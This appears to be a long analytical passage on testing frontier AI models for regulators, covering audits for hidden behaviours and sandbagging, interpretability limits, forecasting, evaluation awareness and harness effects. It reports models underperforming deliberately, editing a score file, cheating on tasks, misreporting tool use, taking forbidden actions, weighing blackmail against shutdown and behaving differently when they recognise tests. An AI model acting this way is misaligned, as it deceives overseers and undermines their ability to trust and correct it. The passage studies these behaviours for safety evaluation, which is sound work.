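In a second, harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain tests. The AI Security Institute, which ran the game, says the red team also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The testers tried ten methods and could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the others. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed because the models imitated weaker models well. Probes were more promising, but the simplest ones also reacted to other behaviours that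 the red team had trained in.

Reading a model's internals also works only while the model is processing the information that testers want. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025) found that internal readings helped an auditor discover what a model had learned to keep secret. But they helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because the model could refuse without first retrieving the secret. The best methods that used only inputs and outputs did better on those questions.

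*AuditBench* is the largest of these comparisons. Its 56 models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a standard or a stronger form of training to stop the models from admitting the behaviour.

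An AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of an investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any one of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It did not read the model's internals at all, but had another model write many varied inputs for the one under investigation. The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

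| Training in the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Standard | Little change |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Sparse autoencoders added little overall but helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation led it to ask about the subject. With each of two tools that did not use the model's internals, it succeeded in 15. In other cases, the sparse autoencoder produced a relevant clue but the agent did not follow it up.

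A more capable investigator might use the same clues better, and the researchers expect that further work on the tools would improve the scores. But they explicitly trained each behaviour into the models, which may make it easier to find than a fault that emerges by accident. *AuditBench* therefore shows that access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit, but it does not show that white-box tools are useless on the newest models.

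A regulator also has to decide how much weight to give a clean result. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest quarter of the *AuditBench* models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%. Both calculations overstate the value of a clean result, because they assume no false alarms, and an agent that makes ten guesses will raise many. Nobody knows which of the planted faults most resembles a real one.

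### What developers have found before release

Anthropic has published the most about using interpretability in its own safety assessments. In one staged scenario from its analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model worked as an email assistant and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did. The lens, an interpretability tool, showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so the good result may have depended partly on the model recognising the test. Switching off the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show how it would behave in a real office.

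For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used interpretability to investigate a case in which the model deceived by omission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares models' internals and estimates how often the model recognised a test without saying so.

In one scenario from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. Anyone could see the edit in the file. A lens used to read the model's internal activity also showed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values, which suggests that it was not making an innocent mistake. This evidence is not conclusive, because programmers also use "data manipulation" for honest editing.

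Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules at the time. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they may not stop a model that already recognises that an action is forbidden. Anthropic still judged the model's overall behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

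These findings changed how Anthropic explained its models' behaviour, but none of these accounts describes the company cancelling a release because of them. According to AllThings.How, suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's recognition of tests increased its deceptive behaviour more than it did in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the finding. The company also chose the methods and which results to publish. Outsiders would have to repeat the analyses on the same weights to check the results.

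According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, developers have a growing reason to do this work because they report that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what newer models are doing, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Explanations that do not hold up

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had given disappointing results in practical tasks. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple probes on the model's raw activations did better than probes on the features that a sparse autoencoder had found, especially with kinds of prompt absent from the training data. This result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against interpretability as a whole, since simple probes are also an interpretability method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*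 (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the team, explains that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering of models towards solving specific safety problems.

Researchers can also read a model's internal information accurately and still be unable to use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in a language model whose answers were still wrong. Changing those representations did not correct the errors, and the paper suggests that later processing compensated for the changes made at a single layer. It recommends that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that seeing a model's internals will help.

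*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the most direct test of interpretability as legal evidence. An explanation is of little use in an audit if two competent analysts using the same model and software reach different conclusions. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on one grammatical task, which was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the money to" with the correct name, "Anna".

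Mahale looked for a circuit, the part of the network's connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. This search requires several technical choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of these choices, using only options that other researchers had published. A program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might put in its technical documentation.

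Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, the statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers (41.1% of combinations), and the next most common attributed it to the late layers (28.5%). Standardising the measure of success, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses give the same statement. With a tolerance of 20%, the share would have to be at least 80%. None of the versions tested passed. Even a statement with only two possible values, written for the person affected by a decision, reached 72.9%.

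The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations gave no circuit, which left some methods overrepresented. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they contained some information. The results may be better on modern models, but a regulator would need someone to demonstrate that before relying on a circuit. Mahale's criterion measures only agreement, and analysts can agree on an explanation that is wrong. A sound test would also require a causal intervention.

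### The missing pass mark

To pass or fail a model on interpretability, a regulator would need a list of behaviours to explain, a way to recognise a correct explanation, and a minimum share of the behaviour that the explanations must cover. Researchers have not agreed on any of these. Orgad and colleagues write that the field lacks agreed standards of success, whereas other areas of machine learning can measure progress by scores on established benchmarks. Guidance for developers has the same gap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) leaves interpretability methods suited to large language models for a future version.

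Progress since then has not produced a measure that a law could adopt. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that individual neurons, the network's basic units, are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

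A legal threshold based on such a percentage could miss harmful behaviour. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful in combination with others. A model could score 70% while the behaviour that mattered depended on the remaining 30%, or on a combination that nobody had examined. GPT-2 XL is also tiny by current standards, and it is too early to tell whether the approach will work on the largest models.

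Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and investigating incidents such as the attacks during cybersecurity tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly describes a full understanding of agents on long tasks as far out of reach, but says researchers can make progress on particular mechanisms, such as those involved in following harmful instructions.

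The Institute was therefore right that interpretability, meaning the ability to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has to be examined on the model itself. Testing the bank's chatbot cannot replace access to the weights. But there is still no accepted test of interpretability that a law could require. A developer told to reach an "appropriate level" would have to choose its own measure and threshold, and a regulator would have no agreed basis for rejecting either.

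## Predictability testing

Predictability should be easier to test than interpretability, because a forecast turns out right or wrong. But a developer may want to forecast what a model will be able to do once it is trained, or how often it will misbehave once people use it. Developers start forecasting ability before training, using smaller or older models, and start forecasting behaviour once the model exists, using tests before release. Article 28b called for "predictability" without distinguishing between the two.

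### Forecasting abilities before training

A language model learns by predicting the next word fragment in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next. Loss falls as developers use more computation for training, usually along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = a·C^(−k) + c

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The constants a and k set the height and steepness of the curve. A developer trains several small models, measures their loss, finds the values of a, k and c that best fit the measurements, and uses them to calculate L for the large model. If k is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above c.

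OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example of predictability testing. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. It did this by extrapolating a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

Nobody can tell from a forecast of loss whether a model will be able to write malware. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI chose which forecasts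 to publish, so its report does not show how often such forecasts fail.

Only the developer can make this kind of forecast, because it requires a series of training runs with the same methods. A bank testing its chatbot, for example, has no comparable runs.

### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls these abilities emergent and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. If so, testers would get little warning of a dangerous ability from a scaling law.

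Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring methods create many of the apparent jumps in model ability. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, its share of correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. In one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

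The scoring method does not explain every sudden improvement in a model's abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models performed at chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scores gave partial credit.

An all-or-nothing score is also often the right one for safety. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network has not reached the database. If a model succeeded at each step independently 90% of the time, it would finish about 3% of its runs. At 97% per step, it would finish about 38%. The jump in completed runs would be real, but a tester who recorded success at each step could have predicted it.

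### How recent forecasts fared

More recent forecasts often use trends across successive models instead of loss. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

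If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best models of June 2026 would have had a horizon of about four hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, its lowest estimate of the model's horizon was 11.3 hours. Doubling every four months would have given about 13 hours, which is much closer. The comparison is rough because METR had since revised its tasks, but the seven-month trend was probably too slow.

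The estimate for Sol is itself very uncertain. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
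| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Both scoring rules are defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who wants to know what Sol can do while following the rules. Someone worried about hacking might count some of the cheating as evidence of ability. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It therefore used the trend to interpret a result that might otherwise have been a test of the trend.

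AISI's trend for hacking ability also became harder to check once Mythos Preview had solved all the longest tasks.

These uncertainties matter under the Code of Practice, which requires a provider to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier. Suppose the next tier starts at a time horizon of 40 hours. A provider whose best model has an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours would reach that tier in about 13 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in about seven months if it doubles every four. If the model's true horizon is already 71 hours, the provider has passed the threshold.

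### What a clean test can rule out

If a model fails at a fixed rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures is the one that makes this probability 5%. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at a rate no higher than 3/n.

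After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use the model ten million times, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the limit after 3,000 clean tests rises to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which 3,000 versions of one question about overdraft fees would not be.

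Most importantly, the tests have to resemble how the model will be used. A bank's testers might write short, polite questions, while its customers paste in half a letter from a solicitor and ask what to do. The testers would then have an upper limit on the failure rate for their own questions, but not for the customers'.

### Extrapolating rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a question it almost always refuses. Some questions are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, even if all of them get harmless answers in an ordinary test. The researchers call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

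They estimate this probability for each question, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. For the riskiest questions, they assume that

−ln p(n) = B·n^(−r)

and use the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample to find B and r. They can then calculate p(n) for a much larger number of questions.

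Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 6 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 120 in a million. The corresponding values of −ln p are 12 and 9, so multiplying n by ten reduces the value by a quarter. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 5.1. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should therefore produce a harmful answer about 6 times in 1,000, although testers who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

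Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%.

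Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions, not just the riskiest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Before a release, underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

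The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when someone asks many questions once each. This chance can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

The method has been checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular services handle billions of requests. Because it relies on ten questions, an unusual sample can distort the forecast. It also assumes that the test questions and later ones come from the same source, but a real attacker would adapt to the model's refusals.

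Developers also want examples of rare failures so they can correct them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic examples. No training method from earlier work did better than running the model until real examples appeared and then training a copy on them. This is expensive when failures are rare, because a failure that occurs once in a million answers takes a million answers on average to find.

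### Forecasts checked against real use

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. They took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model and removed information that could identify the users.
2. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had the new model write the next reply.
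3. They searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated grader counted 20 known kinds, such as deceiving the user about tools.
4. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate of a behavior was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

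When the rate of a problem rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before. The simulation was right in 92% of these cases and the usual test in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

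The simulation did less well against the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it gave better forecasts for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better on average. Rates changed substantially for 11 kinds, and the simulation did better for 8 of these, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change substantially.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation.

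The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, which makes these forecasts stronger evidence than the ones they reconstructed for older models. However, they had changed the method after GPT-5.4's release. In another reconstruction, they found that an audit would have discovered calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but this result covers only one fairly common fault.

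OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The forecasts also left out conversations with attached files and traffic from firms that connect their own products to the model. A bank that connects its chatbot to the model, for example, could not assume that the chatbot would misbehave at the forecast rates.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. If the developer let an unreleased agent act on live systems, the test could cause the harm. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the code and records of earlier responses. They then showed a model one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had neither the code nor the records.

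Outsiders without access to a developer's private conversations can make forecasts from public ones. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could use such a collection for a rough check on a developer's forecasts.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a usable test of predictability in Parliament's sense. A regulator could require a developer to record its forecasts before release and report their errors afterwards. The regulator would still have to decide how large an error to accept, and the test would not cover the rarest failures.

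### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking a model to tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models guessed "test" too often.

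A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the task. Researchers therefore also search its written reasoning for statements that it is being tested, or for metagaming, which is reasoning about how people supervise or grade it. Williams and colleagues used all three measures on GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked separately, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
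| The model writes that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about supervision or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Rates for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. In the classification test, for example, the model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests.

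A model's awareness of being tested can increase during training. In research OpenAI published in September 2025, the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. OpenAI has also reported that metagaming increased during training meant to improve a model's abilities, before any safety training. A developer can therefore make its tests less reliable without intending to.

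A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested in writing significantly more than earlier models did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

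Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. An investigator examines each audit transcript with these tools, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal activity links recognition of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

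These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, because they measure something different. cheema also complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot use the 43% to adjust the model's test results.

### Why awareness weakens a forecast

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,970 of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 30 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in real use is then about 10% (3/30) instead of 0.1% (3/3,000). This is the worst case, since a model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test.

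In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen tested six models at OpenAI to see whether they respected warnings while working as agents, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better during a test.

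The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one changed their success rates substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real situations, and six models are a small sample.

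A small outside test found that one model behaved better when told its task was part of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when a sentence in the instructions said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The sentence also hinted at what the test was measuring, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

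A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer. The score may still help compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A regulator could use such a test to check whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not to estimate how often it will fail.

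Tests can also understate a model's ability if it deliberately underperforms. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers this possible, either because people instruct the model to or because it chooses to, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

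More realistic tests help, but OpenAI expects newer models to recognise test environments that older models did not. Even when a test is built from real conversations, inconsistencies in the simulated tools can reveal that it is a test. Developers therefore have to compare test results with real behaviour for each new generation of models, and they can complete that comparison only after release.

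## Whether results for a model hold for the systems built on it

Nobody can test a model entirely by itself. A tester has to write a prompt and choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how far chance affects the model's choice of words. If the model has to act as well as answer, the tester must also add a harness. "Model-level" is therefore a matter of degree, and every score is for a model with a particular prompt, settings and any harness. How well the score predicts the behaviour of a bank's chatbot built on the model depends on how much these additions affect the results.

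### How much the harness changes a score

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to make sense of the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it.

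ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The choice of harness also changed how much the model's reasoning effort seemed to matter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
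|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. But scores should be compared only when they come from the same harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9%, from the second harness, beside Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself. For a safety test, Astra's higher score is the better guide, because people who use the model through OpenAI's service can have those features too.

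ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records. Every run of a task started from identical files. A program scored the finished work, giving partial credit for completed parts and zero if the model had disclosed sensitive data or broken another safety rule. No harness was best for every model. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points higher. By comparison, when all ten models ran in the same harness, OpenCode, their scores were within 11.7 points of each other.

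Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of these gaps are due to chance. Liu and Han (2026) measured the effect of chance in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses on programming tasks, then repeating many of the runs unchanged. Switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

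They did find real effects in particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The lower score with Qwen was associated with answers that had reached a length limit and that OpenCode did not let the model continue.

The size of the effect also varies in other comparisons. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, harnesses changed the average score by less than one point, while models differed by 27.2 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a 28-point gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on general-assistant tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One of the three harnesses also had different tools from the others.

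The large gaps that researchers have explained mostly arose because the harness did not give the model something it needed, such as its earlier reasoning, room to finish an answer or tools it could operate. Among harnesses that provide these things, switching from one to another often changes results no more than chance does. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. Yao and colleagues found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses, but in Starace's harder tasks the most capable Anthropic model varied the most.

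### Whether safety scores hold up

These studies measured ability, while *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs in a harness. Six models answered questions that tested for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They answered both directly and in three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

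Two of the harnesses changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third splits a question into parts for separate workers and then combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of this drop probably came from how the test measured safety. When the third harness split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered an open question instead. Gringras found that this change in format alone could move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, up or down depending on the benchmark.

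The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A firm therefore can't estimate its own system's safety score by subtracting a standard amount from the published one. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs testing. The study did not cover dangerous abilities or agents that take harmful actions, where the harness could have a larger or smaller effect.

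### How testers allow for the surroundings

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models in several harnesses to find out what the models themselves can do. For judging a finished product, it suggests treating the harness as part of what is tested.

Using several harnesses creates a statistical problem, because the highest of seven scores may be due to luck. Testers can check by rerunning the combination that scored highest. They also need enough tasks to detect real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points four times in five.

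Testers also run the model with its safeguards off and then on, because a low rate of harmful answers with the safeguards on could mean either that the model is harmless or that the safeguards work well.

Even a setting that has nothing to do with safety can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A customer whose coding agent has web access might find it useful that the agent can look up existing solutions, but the score would have been a poor measure of the model's ability to write its own.

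### What only system tests find

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, including bare models and finished applications. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product, and the product may also have weaknesses unrelated to the model.

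One of their cases was a service that used AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of ordinary video software, which could have let an attacker reach the service's internal resources. Nobody could have found this fault by questioning the model. The operators updated the software and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the team extracted users' private data by combining a weakness in a model with the access its surrounding system gave it.

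Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the user. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative. An answer that would be harmless to a novelist researching a character could hurt such a person. The setting also affects how much harm an error does. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a model for creative writing with using the same model to summarise patient records.

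Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, describe a similar problem with speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure this error rate in the model but may not know whether a court uses the software, where the mistakes do more harm if they enter the official record. Raman and colleagues therefore want the organisations that deploy AI to test it where they use it. They also doubt that carefully selecting training data can ensure fairness, which weakens the Future of Life Institute's argument that developers could prevent discrimination at the source.

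Microsoft's account shows that system tests find faults that model tests miss. It does not show how often this happens, because it describes selected cases and does not count the faults found by each type of test.

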